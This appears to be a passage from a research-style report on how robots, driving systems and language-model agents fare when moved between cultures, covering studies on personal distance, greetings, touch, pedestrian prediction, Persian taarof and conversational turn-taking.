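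Comparing 60 centimetres with 4 somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the first figure is the gap between the two most extreme of 42 countries and the second is the gap between two halves of the whole sample. The Romanian average also came from only 56 people, 48 of them women. But the mix of sexes explains less than a centimetre of the gap between the countries, because women made up 86% of the Romanian sample and 65% of the Argentine one, and the average difference between women and men was only 3.7 centimetres. For this habit, knowing someone's country helps more than knowing their age or sex.

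Region is an unreliable guide to how far apart people prefer to stand. The anthropologist Edward Hall had sorted the world into "contact" cultures, which included Latin America, southern Europe and the Arab countries, and "noncontact" ones, which stand further apart. But Saudi Arabia was among the three countries in the survey that preferred the most distance from strangers. Bulgaria was among the three that preferred the least, while people in neighbouring Romania kept strangers furthest away. Preferred distance also depends on the relationship. Romanians let people they were close to come within about 50 centimetres, one of the shortest distances in the survey, so a robot that used a single distance for Romania would get it wrong with some people.

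These preferences are also for standing and talking, and people reported them on paper in 2013. Sorokowska and colleagues acknowledge that people's real choices may differ. The results are a reasonable first guess for a robot that holds conversations, and a weaker one for a robot that only needs to get past people.

A national average is even less useful when the agent will meet one specific group of people. Bicchieri and colleagues use the term "reference network" for the people whose behaviour and opinions someone takes into account. A father deciding about his daughter's marriage may consider other families in his village and relatives further away, but not strangers in distant cities. For an agent in a hospital corridor, the relevant people are the staff, patients and visitors who use it, some of whom may have learned their walking conventions in another country.

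Seven of the eight *ACME* sites were university campuses, and the left-hand pattern in Japan comes from visitors to one museum in Tokyo. The National University of Singapore and that museum supplied 74% of all the trajectories, so an average over the whole dataset would mostly describe those two places. An owner cannot learn from these data how people walk in a Singapore factory or a Japanese railway station.

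The same people can also behave differently from one hour to the next. Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, recorded people walking around the Washington, DC, area with sensors on their heads. On many routes they made three recordings, one casual, one neutral and one in a rush, because hurrying may change how fast people walk and how much distance they keep from others. Observers should therefore cover the hours when the agent will work. If the night shift walks differently from the day shift, an average of the two would not accurately describe either shift.

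### What people want from a robot

A robot that perfectly copies how people behave among themselves might still be unwelcome, since people may want a heavy machine to keep further away than a colleague would. Nguyen and colleagues describe frequent debate over whether robots should move through public spaces as humans do.

A robot can't learn everything it needs to do by watching people. In *ACME*, operators in Singapore and Spain could make their robots announce "Attention, Robot Here". The Singapore operators used the phrase across a wider range of conditions, and the researchers suggest that this was because their robot stood at most 40 centimetres tall and was easy to miss in a crowd. The Spanish robot was 1.33 metres tall, so this comparison also can't isolate the effect of culture, since both the country and the robot differed. Pedestrians of ordinary height have little reason to announce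 themselves, so watching them would not have shown when the robot should.

The survey of the receiving group should therefore ask separately what people expect of the robot, ideally after they have seen it move. Stratton and colleagues had participants rate the robot's competence, their own discomfort, and how demanding the task was after each trial. They paired these ratings with recordings of the exact paths that the people and robot took, so a researcher can check whether people liked the movements that looked most natural.

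## Robots and cars moved without adaptation

Owners who have compared an agent's habits with local ones still need to know what problems a mismatch would cause if they deployed the agent unchanged. In the robot experiments below, researchers scripted robots to follow one culture's manners and presented them to people from another. The results show how people react to foreign manners, but not how reliably a trained robot would keep the manners it had learned when moved to another culture.

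### Standing at the wrong distance

Eresha, Häring and colleagues (2013), in *Investigating the Influence of Culture on Proxemic Behaviors for Humanoid Robots*, first let people choose how far to stand from robots. Twelve Arab and twelve German participants each entered a room where a 56-centimetre-tall humanoid robot stood. They placed a second robot near it and then stood where they felt comfortable for a three-way conversation. The Arab participants stood an average of 66 centimetres from the robots and the German participants 86 centimetres. The two groups were about equally tall, so height doesn't explain the difference.

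The researchers then had the robots do the approaching, with mostly the same participants. The two robots walked up to each person and stopped at 65 centimetres in one run and 85 in the other. Each group split evenly over which run it preferred. If a 20-centimetre mismatch mattered, the Arab participants should have preferred 65 centimetres and the German participants 85.

About half the participants hadn't noticed that the distance changed. Other things bothered them more. The researchers had the robots talk gibberish so that the content wouldn't influence anyone, and the robots sometimes looked away because their face detection failed. Two German participants thought the robots were planning to attack them.

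Of the thirteen people who noticed the distance and weren't distracted by other problems, nine preferred their own group's distance, three preferred the other group's, and one had no preference. If the twelve with a preference had chosen at random, nine or more would have picked their own group's distance about 7% of the time. The researchers also singled out these thirteen only after the full sample hadn't shown the result they hoped for, so this is weak evidence that the mismatch mattered. People who preferred the closer approach had reported less anxiety about robots beforehand, whichever group they came from.

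So a real difference in preferred distance doesn't necessarily cause a noticeable problem. People may keep a certain distance when they position themselves, but barely notice the distance when a robot chooses it. A robot that stops 20 centimetres too close may be a smaller problem than one that looks away while someone is talking to it.

### Foreign greetings and indirect advice

Greetings produced a clearer reaction. Trovato, Zecca and colleagues (2013), in *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction*, showed 61 people in Egypt and Japan recordings that appeared to be live video calls with two robots. The robots were the same machine in different colours. One bowed, greeted the participant in Japanese and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. The other raised a hand, greeted the participant in Arabic and spoke English with an Arabic accent. A student introduced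 each robot, using the same words and gestures of greeting.

An examiner counted frowns, head shakes and other signs of discomfort. The table gives the average number per participant.

| Participants | Japanese student | Japanese-style robot | Arabic-speaking student | Arabic-style robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, unfamiliar with the Middle East (18) | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Japanese, familiar with it (12) | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
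| Egyptians, familiar with Japan (13) | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Egyptians, unfamiliar with Japan (18) | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

People who didn't know the other culture showed far more discomfort with the foreign robot than those who did, although many of those who knew the culture had sought it out and may simply have liked it. Nationality alone would have predicted these reactions poorly. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding by Marchesi and colleagues that people's own cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of whether they socially included robots.

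The counts may be biased because the examiner who made them also ran the video and knew which robot was on the screen. The participants' own ratings are a partial check. Those who didn't know the other culture rated the robot with their home style as culturally closer. But participants' ratings of how safe they felt did not change significantly after they met either robot.

The cause of the discomfort is less clear, because the language, accent and gestures all changed together. Egyptians unfamiliar with Japan preferred the Arabic-style robot's gesture by only 0.17 points on a five-point scale, its greeting words by 0.56, and its spoken English by 1.39. For them, much of the problem may have been an accent they found hard to follow rather than bad manners. Japanese participants unfamiliar with the Middle East showed the opposite pattern, preferring their home-style robot's gesture by 0.56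 points and its greeting words by 0.72, but its English by only 0.11. Trovato and colleagues propose a follow-up in which both robots speak a language foreign to the participants and only the gestures differ.

A robot's phrasing can also affect whether people take its advice. Eresha and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which Rau, Li and Li varied how directly a robot made recommendations to Chinese and German users, and whether it spoke their native language or English. An implicit recommendation might be a remark that many visitors like a certain restaurant, while an explicit one might tell the listener to go there. The Chinese participants found the robot more likeable, trustworthy and credible when it was implicit, but the German participants were less likely to accept its implicit recommendations. A robot moved from China to Germany could therefore give the same good advice and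 be ignored because of its phrasing, and its owners might mistakenly blame the advice.

### Touch meant for another culture

Touch can lose its meaning altogether in another culture, whereas a foreign greeting is usually still recognisable as a greeting. Ren and Belpaeme (2025) found this loss of meaning in an experiment with 90 people, reported in *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction*. They asked three OpenAI language models to describe touches to the forearm or hand that would express twelve emotions in a Chinese setting, a Belgian setting or no particular culture. For anger, one Belgian version was a swift slap to the back of the hand, and one Chinese version was a quick, firm drag down the arm.

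Eighteen Chinese and eighteen Belgian participants judged descriptions written for their own culture, and equal numbers judged descriptions written for the other culture. The remaining eighteen, whose culture was unspecified, judged the neutral versions. Each participant read 36 descriptions, three for each of twelve emotions, and matched each description to one of the emotions or "none of these". Random guessing would be right 7.7% of the time.

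The table combines the Chinese and Belgian participants, so each percentage for a single emotion rests on 108 judgements.

| Intended emotion | Touch written for the participant's culture | Touch written for the other culture |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 54.6% | 25.0% |
| Love | 42.6% | 12.0% |
| Sympathy | 38.9% | 13.9% |
| Fear | 34.3% | 17.6% |
| Gratitude | 24.1% | 5.6% |
| Surprise | 23.1% | 13.9% |
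| All twelve emotions | 22.7% | 10.6% |

Accuracy fell by more than half, to not far above chance. Because Chinese and Belgian participants judged the same descriptions, the drop can't come from one set being vaguer than the other. The six emotions listed individually were those that both groups recognised above chance when the culture matched. Even with a match, hardly anyone recognised pride, envy or embarrassment, so a mismatch could not lower accuracy much.

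Combining the groups also avoids an inconsistency in the published results. For the mismatched groups, the number of correct answers often does not match the percentage correct. For love, for example, one group gave 12 correct answers out of 54, which is 22.2%, but that percentage is listed beside the other group. The columns seem to have been swapped, so it is unclear which emotions each group recognised in the other culture's touch. The average is 10% or 11% for both groups, so the overall loss is the same either way.

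Participants also found the foreign touches less acceptable. When they imagined the robot touching a person, they called 29% of the touches written for their own culture inappropriate, compared with 37% of those written for the other culture.

Participants in this experiment read descriptions of touch in English, a foreign language for both groups, and imagined the contact rather than experiencing it. The descriptions reflect what language models associate with Chinese and Belgian touch, which may differ from how people in either place behave. The experiment shows that people can misread manners written for another group, but a robot that learned from real Belgians might do better or worse in China.

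### Predictors that cross a border

A car also needs to anticipate what the people around it will do. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) measured how well programs trained on pedestrians in one country predicted those in the other. Sixty people in Saarbrücken and sixty in Tokyo wore virtual-reality headsets and each crossed the same kind of simulated two-lane street sixty times. Cars came from both directions at 30 kilometres an hour, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. After data cleaning, 6,945 crossings remained.

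The programs predicted how large a gap a pedestrian would accept, whether the pedestrian would use a zebra crossing where there was one, and what path they would take. In the table, a neural network makes the first two predictions, and a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, predicts the paths. Each row uses the same country's pedestrians for testing, none of whom appeared in the training data.

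| Prediction | Country of test | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, average error | Germany | 1.13 s | 1.10 s |
| | Japan | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
| Use of zebra crossing, accuracy | Germany | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| | Japan | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Path, predicted before stepping out, average error | Germany | 0.73 m | 0.79 m |
| | Japan | 0.85 m | 1.01 m |
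| Path, predicted on stepping out, average error | Germany | 0.43 m | 0.44 m |
| | Japan | 0.47 m | 0.47 m |

Gap prediction transferred with almost no loss, even though the pedestrians differed. The Tokyo participants waited longer (a median of 12.7 seconds, against 9.5 in Saarbrücken) and on average accepted slightly larger gaps. In both countries, the neural network relied most on how many gaps the person had let pass, the largest of those gaps, and how long the person had waited. People who had let several gaps go by accepted smaller ones in both places. The linear and random forest models differed more between countries, relying more on traffic in the far lane in Germany and in the near lane in Japan.

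The program may have transferred well while doing little more than guessing a typical gap. When people crossed alone, the median accepted gap was 6.5 seconds in both countries, so such a guess would work about equally well in either one. The error of about one second is also large when the gaps range from 2.5 to 8.5 seconds.

The effect of moving a program between countries is clearer at zebra crossings, where wrong predictions rose from 6.3 to 8.7 per hundred in Germany and from 5.5 to 8.3 in Japan. The drop in accuracy also depended on the type of program. When the researchers split the data by crossing instead of by person, a random forest trained in Germany correctly predicted 82.7% of Japanese crossings, compared with 91.6% for one trained in Japan.

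Neural networks trained on German paths predicted Japanese paths less accurately than those trained on Japanese paths when they had to make the prediction before the pedestrian stepped out. Their average error was 1.21 metres, compared with 0.84 metres for the networks trained in Japan. Networks trained on Japanese paths predicted German paths about as well as those trained in Germany. The German participants who crossed away from the zebra markings tended to walk closer to them, and some changed their minds while crossing. The Japanese participants usually decided beforehand and walked more directly. A network trained on German paths could therefore predict detours that Japanese pedestrians didn't make.

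That loss almost disappeared for the random forest once its inputs also included the pedestrian's distance from the cars and the zebra crossing at the moment of stepping out. These measurements reflect much of what the pedestrian has already decided, so the prediction depends less on national habits. But a car that waits for them gets its best prediction only when the pedestrian is already entering the road.

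Average error also doesn't show which way a prediction is wrong. A program trained on cautious pedestrians would tend to expect people elsewhere to wait for larger gaps in traffic than they need, and a car that relied on it might brake late. The opposite mistake would make the car brake for people who didn't intend to cross. Zhang and colleagues didn't connect their predictors to a car, so they didn't measure either effect on braking. Virtual traffic can't hurt anyone, so people may take chances with it that they wouldn't take on a real street.

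Programs that estimate people's feelings have a similar problem. *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (2018) describes a humanoid robot that helps in therapy for autistic children and must estimate how engaged a child is. The study used about 500,000 samples of video, sound and bodily signals from children in different cultures. The researchers had found significant differences in how children expressed emotion and engagement, both between cultures and between individual children, so they built a program that adjusts to the culture and the child.

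Those differences are a good reason to test an engagement estimator before moving it, but we can't tell from them how much accuracy it would lose. The pedestrians in Tokyo and Saarbrücken also behaved differently, and the effect of moving a program between the two cities ranged from no loss of accuracy to about twice as many wrong predictions, depending on the type of program, what it predicted and what information it had. An estimator could lose little accuracy if it relied on signs of engagement that children in both cultures share.

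### Breaking a law and following a foreign habit

Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises, can fail abroad by breaking a local rule or by following a foreign convention, and the two failures are easy to confuse. If a system drives into a bus lane during restricted hours and its owner gets a fine, it may have lacked the local rule or misread the sign. Neither error necessarily involves a foreign convention. If the system waits at a junction for a gap much larger than local drivers leave, while a queue builds up behind it, it is following another place's driving habits, even though it has broken no law.

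Engineers can separate these causes by returning to the same spot and changing one thing at a time. If the system stays out of the bus lane once they give it the restricted hours, the problem was that it lacked the rule. If it has the rule and still enters the lane, they can check whether it detected the sign. For the junction, they can compare the gaps the system accepts with those local drivers accept.

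Traffic fines are therefore a poor measure of whether a car has adapted, because they reflect some broken laws but almost nothing about habits that merely annoy or confuse other drivers. Some differences involve both law and convention. Simulated cars moved from Boston to Singapore, for example, had to switch sides of the road, and a car that kept to its old side would break the law.

### Whether people excuse a robot

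All these problems might be smaller if people expect less of machines. People might blame a robot less than a person for standing too close, since the robot perhaps can't know better. *Making Appearances* (Joosse, Lohse and colleagues, 2021) found some support for this. In the study, 85 people, most of them Dutch, searched for figures on a crowded poster while either a robot or an actor came uncomfortably close. Observers scored the participants' reactions from video on a scale from 3 to 15, and the average total was 11.3 for the actor and 9.7 for the robot.

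The researchers suggest that people are more lenient towards robots, but their total for reactions included pleasant expressions as well as anxious ones, and people showed more of both towards the actor. Physical avoidance, such as stepping back, didn't differ significantly. Participants may have reacted less to the robot because they found it less socially important, not because they were more forgiving. They could also hear the robot's motors as it approached, while the actor wore quiet shoes. Joosse and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 136 participants for adequate statistical power. Coming too close also broke the participants' own norm, so the experiment didn't test a foreign convention.

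The greeting experiment did compare robots with humans, and its results point the other way. Among Egyptians unfamiliar with Japan, a Japanese greeting from a student produced only 0.05 more signs of discomfort per person than an Arabic one. When robots gave the greetings, the difference was 0.77. Among Japanese participants unfamiliar with the Middle East, the corresponding figures were 0.05 for the student and 0.45 for the robots. Participants seem to have excused the foreign student more readily than the foreign robot. The comparison isn't perfect, because the robots also introduced themselves and said goodbye, which probably gave participants more time to show discomfort.

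People hold robots to different standards in some respects. Several participants in the greeting experiment didn't answer the robots, and one common reason was that nobody would think them impolite for it. In the touch experiment, people judging descriptions written for their own culture called 29% of a robot's touches inappropriate, but 12% of a person's touches to a robot. Both figures rose when the touch came from the other culture, so a mismatch still mattered despite the different standard for robots.

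Giving a robot local manners may not please people either. In *S.E.A.G.R*, Hussain, Bhura and colleagues (2026) designed a robot that chooses a bow, a handshake or another greeting based on the nationality linked to a visitor's badge. They haven't yet tested it with users, and they warn that a bow or a namaste could seem patronising from a machine that doesn't look human.

General attitudes to robots complicate any comparison between countries. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), Zeng, Fechner and colleagues showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan the same picture of a cleaning robot, with a description of an encounter. Acceptance of such robots in their city averaged 5.74 out of 7 in Germany and 5.44 in Japan. Participants in Japan also felt more threatened, averaging 3.19 for emotional threat compared with 2.38 in Germany. In both countries, people accepted the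 robot more readily when they thought social norms favoured it.

The robot's manners never varied, so the survey can't show whether either group would excuse foreign manners. It does show how an owner could misread the results of moving a robot from Germany to Japan. If ratings fell by 0.3 points after the move, general attitudes alone could account for the drop, even if the robot's manners suited Japan perfectly. To find out how much the manners affected ratings, the owner would have to show people in Japan the same robot with German manners and with Japanese ones.

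## Politeness and turn-taking carried into another language community

An agent can speak a language perfectly and still not follow its speakers' conventions. Suppose a traveller in Tehran has an agent on her phone that settles her bills. At the end of a taxi ride it asks, in faultless Persian, how much she owes, and the driver replies that she should be his guest. The agent takes the offer literally, thanks him and doesn't pay. But the driver was refusing the money out of politeness and expected her to insist on paying.

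*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) uses this driver's reply to introduce taarof, the Persian practice of ritual offers and refusals. Taarof is a convention because both sides know that the first refusal may not be meant, and a social norm because people may think badly of someone who skips it.

Dinner guests do much the same as the driver. According to Cultural Atlas' *Iranian Culture*, an online guide, guests should protest politely each time the host offers another serving, and then accept. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (2026) describes the ritual as lasting three rounds. A serving robot would have to work out whether a refusal was polite or sincere, because it would clear hungry guests' plates if it took the first refusal literally and pester full guests if it ignored every refusal.

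### The taarof benchmark

Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references and wrote 100 role-play scenarios. They used GPT-4, a language model, to produce variants with different surface details, which helped bring the total to 450 scenarios. Five native speakers reviewed them all. Each scenario gives a place, two roles, an opening line and the kind of reply that Persian etiquette requires. In one, a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers some to an employee, who should decline at first.

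About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be out of place. For example, when an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers the chief executive a cup, declining could seem disrespectful.

Five language models answered without seeing the expected replies, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer met the expectation. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers, who typically learn the language at home while growing up in another country, and 11 non-Iranians.

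| Who answered | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had never learned taarof. Their high scores in the right-hand column aren't evidence that they knew when to avoid it, because a model that never used taarof would get those scenarios right. The overall score is misleading too. DeepSeek V3 had the best, at 56.2%, but a model that performed taarof flawlessly in every scenario would score about 70%, despite failing every scenario where taarof should be avoided.

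A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3, a small open model, as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Typical failures were accepting an offer at once and thanking someone for a compliment without playing it down.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) suggests that models do badly because they have learned mostly from other languages. That may be part of the reason, but more Persian text isn't enough to fix the problem. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian, scored 40.7% where taarof was expected, slightly below the original.

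### What Persian prompts and training changed

The same models did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. Where taarof was expected, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, while GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. An owner who tests an agent in Persian could therefore overestimate how well it will behave when the same Iranian users write to it in English. The gains alone don't show better judgement, since a model that used taarof indiscriminately in Persian would also gain.

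Naming the country in an English prompt had less effect. Removing the words "in Iran" hardly changed the scores of the three larger models, though it lowered Llama 3's score by 11.7 points and Dorna's by 4.5.

Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 taarof. They put twelve worked examples in its prompt, and separately trained it on 532 examples in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce good replies, and direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They kept 105 scenarios for testing. Judging by the percentages, 78 of these called for taarof and 27 didn't.

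| Version of Llama 3 | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 79.5% | 70.4% |

In scenarios where taarof was expected, the twelve examples alone raised the score to 57.6%, nearly as much as supervised fine-tuning did. Preference optimisation brought the model close to the native speakers' 81.8%. However, GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and also judged the test, so the model may partly have learned to give replies that GPT-4 rates highly. The test and training scenarios also came from the same list of taarof types, so a high score doesn't show that the model could handle a ritual it hadn't been trained on. It also doesn't show that the model could keep a ritual going for several rounds, because each scenario asks for a single reply.

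### Recognising, producing and overusing taarof

A model may reply wrongly because it does not recognise the ritual, recognises it but fails to produce a suitable answer, or uses a ritual reply where a plain one is right.

The evidence suggests that the larger models mainly failed to recognize when to use taarof. GPT-4o scored 33 points higher when prompted in Persian instead of English, with no retraining, so it could already produce many of the right replies. The English prompt didn't trigger them, even when it explicitly set the scene in Iran. The evidence is weaker for Llama 3, because it could have learned both when and how to use taarof from the twelve examples.

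Someone can recognize a convention and still fail to follow it. Some of the non-Iranian participants avoided replies that would have felt rude or insincere to them. The trained Llama 3 also made mistakes of this kind. In one scenario, a boss suggests going out for sushi, and an employee who is allergic to seafood should at first avoid mentioning the allergy. The model had learned to sound deferential and praised the idea, but it also announced that it would choose a restaurant without seafood, a request it should have withheld.

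After preference optimisation, the model answered 19 of the 27 scenarios without taarof correctly, up from 17. Its errors on these scenarios therefore did not increase overall, although training on taarof could easily have made the model overuse it. Native speakers scored much higher, at 90.9%, but 27 scenarios are too few for a precise comparison, and the participants answered a different selection.

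Some replies followed the etiquette for the wrong reason. When a female co-worker offered to share her lunch, GPT-4o declined, as taarof required, but explained that sharing food would be inappropriate given their genders. GPT-4o met expectations in 43.6% of scenarios with a female user and 30.9% of matched scenarios with a male user, although the expected reply was the same. An auditor who counted only refusals would mistake such a stereotype about Iran for knowledge of taarof.

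All five models date from 2024, so their scores are a historical baseline rather than a measure of current models. The scenarios are public, and owners can run them on the model they plan to deploy. But newer models may have been trained on them, so it would be wise to add unpublished scenarios written by local speakers.

### Other languages, and agents that act

A reply that suits one language community can be a poor choice in another that also values indirectness. *PragAlign* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people write replies in Chinese and Japanese. In Chinese, its suggestions ranked significantly above those of both comparison systems. In Japanese, they came first most often, but the overall differences weren't significant. Judgements of what was appropriate agreed across the two languages in only 5 of 10 matched cases, though ten cases are too few to establish how often the two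 communities differ.

When an agent carries out tasks, a misreading leads to a mistaken action and not only an awkward sentence. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 tasks in simulated environments where the user left important requirements unstated, such as protecting privacy, ensuring accessibility and avoiding catastrophic mistakes. The agent could discover these requirements by exploring the environment. The best model passed 48.3% of the tasks.

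None of those tasks tested foreign politeness, so the result isn't direct evidence about taarof. But it suggests that an agent might end the taxi ride without paying partly because it is bad at inferring unstated wishes in general. An owner can check by giving the agent a similar task from its source group, such as one where a friend says "don't worry about it" but clearly expects repayment. If the agent fails that too, teaching it taarof will solve only part of the problem.

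### Gaps of a fifth of a second

A voice agent also has to know when to speak. In casual conversation, the silence between turns averages about 200 milliseconds, but a speaker needs at least 600 to produce a single word and about 1,500 to prepare a short sentence. *Universal Properties of Interaction* explains that people manage this by predicting how the other person's sentence will end and planning their reply while still listening.

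Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages. In all ten, people avoided talking at the same time and kept the silences between turns short. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* reports that their answers to yes-or-no questions began an average of 208 milliseconds after the question ended. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the slowest, at 469.

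The same factors affected how quickly people answered in every language studied. People confirmed faster than they denied, and answered faster when they nodded or shook their heads, or when the questioner was looking at them. Stivers and colleagues think people are so sensitive to small differences in tempo that they perceive another group's style of conversation as fundamentally different.

Differences within a language can also matter. In the English telephone calls that Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* analyses, the median gap between turns was 130 milliseconds when two men talked and 30 when two women did. That 100-millisecond difference is about a fifth of the one between the Japanese and Danish averages.

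*Human turn-taking development* cites a later study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. Some communities wait much longer, such as speakers of Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, whose gap between question and answer averaged 750 milliseconds over 62 conversational exchanges, according to *Expanded transition spaces*. The methods differ from those of Stivers and colleagues, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

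Many voice agents wait for about a second of silence before they reply. That is longer than the average gap in any of these languages, so the agent seems slow everywhere. It also interrupts people, because they often pause longer in the middle of a turn than between turns. A shorter wait can suit one community but not another. An agent that repeated its question after 600 milliseconds of silence would rarely talk over Japanese speakers, but it would often talk over Garrwa speakers who were about to answer.

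### Predicting who will speak next

Voice activity projection predicts turns instead of waiting for silence. A neural network takes as input up to 20 seconds of audio from two people, each on a separate channel, and continually predicts when each will be speaking over the next two seconds. It divides those two seconds into four intervals, ending at 0.2, 0.6, 1.2 and 2 seconds, and treats each person as either mostly speaking or mostly silent in each interval. Two people and four intervals give eight yes-or-no values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, and the network assigns a probability to each.

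Suppose Anna is finishing a sentence. If the most likely pattern has Anna silent throughout and Ben speaking from the second interval on, Ben is about to take over. If it has Anna speaking throughout and Ben only in the first interval, he is probably just saying "mm-hm". The program predicts who will speak in the next 0.6 seconds by adding up each person's probabilities of speech in the first two intervals and comparing the totals.

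Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection*, trained separate models on English, Mandarin and Japanese, and one on all three. Whenever both people fell silent, the models predicted whether the same person would continue or the other would start. In the English recordings, the same person continued about nine times in ten, so a model that always predicted this would be about 90% accurate. The researchers therefore averaged the accuracy for continuations and the accuracy for changes of speaker, so that any model that always makes the same prediction scores 50%.

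| Training language | Tested on English | Tested on Mandarin | Tested on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.6% | 68.6% | 59.4% |
| Mandarin | 65.3% | 84.5% | 59.7% |
| Japanese | 64.5% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| All three | 77.2% | 84.6% | 76.5% |

On Mandarin, the English model beat guessing by a little over half as much as the Mandarin model did. On Japanese, it beat guessing by about two fifths as much as the Japanese model did. The trilingual model roughly matched each single-language model, though it had three times as much training data.

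The difference in language may not account for the whole loss. The English and Mandarin recordings were telephone conversations, while the Japanese ones were online travel consultations between a customer and someone playing a travel agent. The speaker changed after 43% of the silences in the Japanese test, compared with 10% in the English one. A model trained on casual phone calls could easily make errors on a consultation in the same language.

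In *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) used telephone calls in English, Spanish, German, Mandarin and Japanese, all from a single collection. They trained a small detector on the output of an unchanged multilingual speech network to recognise the end of a turn in one language. They measured the probability that the detector would score a moment at the end of a turn above a moment in mid-speech. This probability was on average only 0.017 lower in a new language than in the training language. It fell by about 0.07 when the network could not use audio from after the moment being scored, which a live agent never has.

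The tasks differ, so this doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. The new detector should respond whenever someone finishes an utterance, even if the same person continues after more than half a second of silence, and it doesn't have to predict who speaks next. Sharon and colleagues also excluded turn ends where the speakers overlapped, which removed about 40% of turn ends in English and 55% in Japanese. Recognising a finished utterance seems to carry over well between languages, perhaps better than judging whether the speaker wants a reply. The multilingual speech network probably helped too, since Inoue and colleagues built their main models on a network trained on English.

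### Spoken agents in a second language

*M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested open-source voice agents that can listen while they talk. It measured how often they took their turn after a user had finished and how often they spoke during a user's pause. Moshi, an English agent, took its turn 73% of the time and spoke during 26% of pauses. J-Moshi, a version trained further on Japanese conversations, took its turn only 32% of the time and spoke during 23% of pauses. LLM-jp-Moshi, another Japanese version, took its turn 84% of the time but also spoke during 69% of pauses.

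The test itself may have caused much of this apparent failure to recognize Japanese turn ends. The conversation included the agents' own earlier replies, and the recorded user's next line didn't always fit them. When the researchers removed the earlier conversation, the difference between the two rates rose from 9 to 47 points for J-Moshi and from 15 to 68 for LLM-jp-Moshi, but fell from 48 to 3 for Moshi. Both Japanese agents could evidently distinguish many pauses from turn ends, at least when they heard a single turn.

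In *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue*, Soltani and Boulianne (2026) tested agents on a language the agents weren't built for. The table compares PersonaPlex, an English agent, with the people in the original French conversations. The Canadian recordings of these conversations are calls, mostly between friends and family, and the European ones are hotel and tourist enquiries.

| Measure | PersonaPlex, English | PersonaPlex, Canadian French | People, Canadian French | PersonaPlex, European French | People, European French |
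|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the turn when the speaker finished | 94% | 79% | 77% | 80% | 99% |
| Average delay | 0.32 s | 0.88 s | 0.17 s | 1.13 s | 0.33 s |
| Spoke during a pause | 30% | 45% | 19% | 23% | 4% |
| Quality of replies to interruptions, out of 5 | 4.70 | 0.15 | 1.93 | 0.15 | 2.83 |

PersonaPlex took fewer turns in French than in English. In the Canadian calls, it took turns about as often as people did, so the drop there may reflect how friends talk on the phone rather than missed French cues. It failed more clearly in the European enquiries, where people nearly always replied but PersonaPlex missed a fifth of its turns. In both sets, it was also slower than people and spoke during more pauses. Freeze-Omni, another English agent, took turns and interrupted pauses at similar rates in both languages.

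The content of the replies was much worse. Both English agents scored below 0.5 out of 5 for their answers to French interruptions, because the score depends on responding to what the user said. An owner who measured only the timing of Freeze-Omni's replies could wrongly conclude that it was ready for French speakers.

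## Training an agent to rely less on any one convention

Owners sometimes have to train an agent before they know who will work with it. A company that sells the same corridor robot to hospitals in Boston and Singapore may not be able to adapt each robot to its users before shipping it. The company can still train the robot to rely less on any one convention, either by steering training away from arbitrary choices or by having the robot practise with partners who make those choices differently.

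### Avoiding arbitrary choices

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a training method that uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its actions and situations that leave the game unchanged. In ordinary self-play, an agent can choose arbitrarily between symmetrical options because its copy learns to make the same choice. Other-Play removes this advantage by relabelling the game at random, separately for each player, in every training episode.

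Self-play maximizes *J*(π₁, π₂), the expected joint score of two policies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ.

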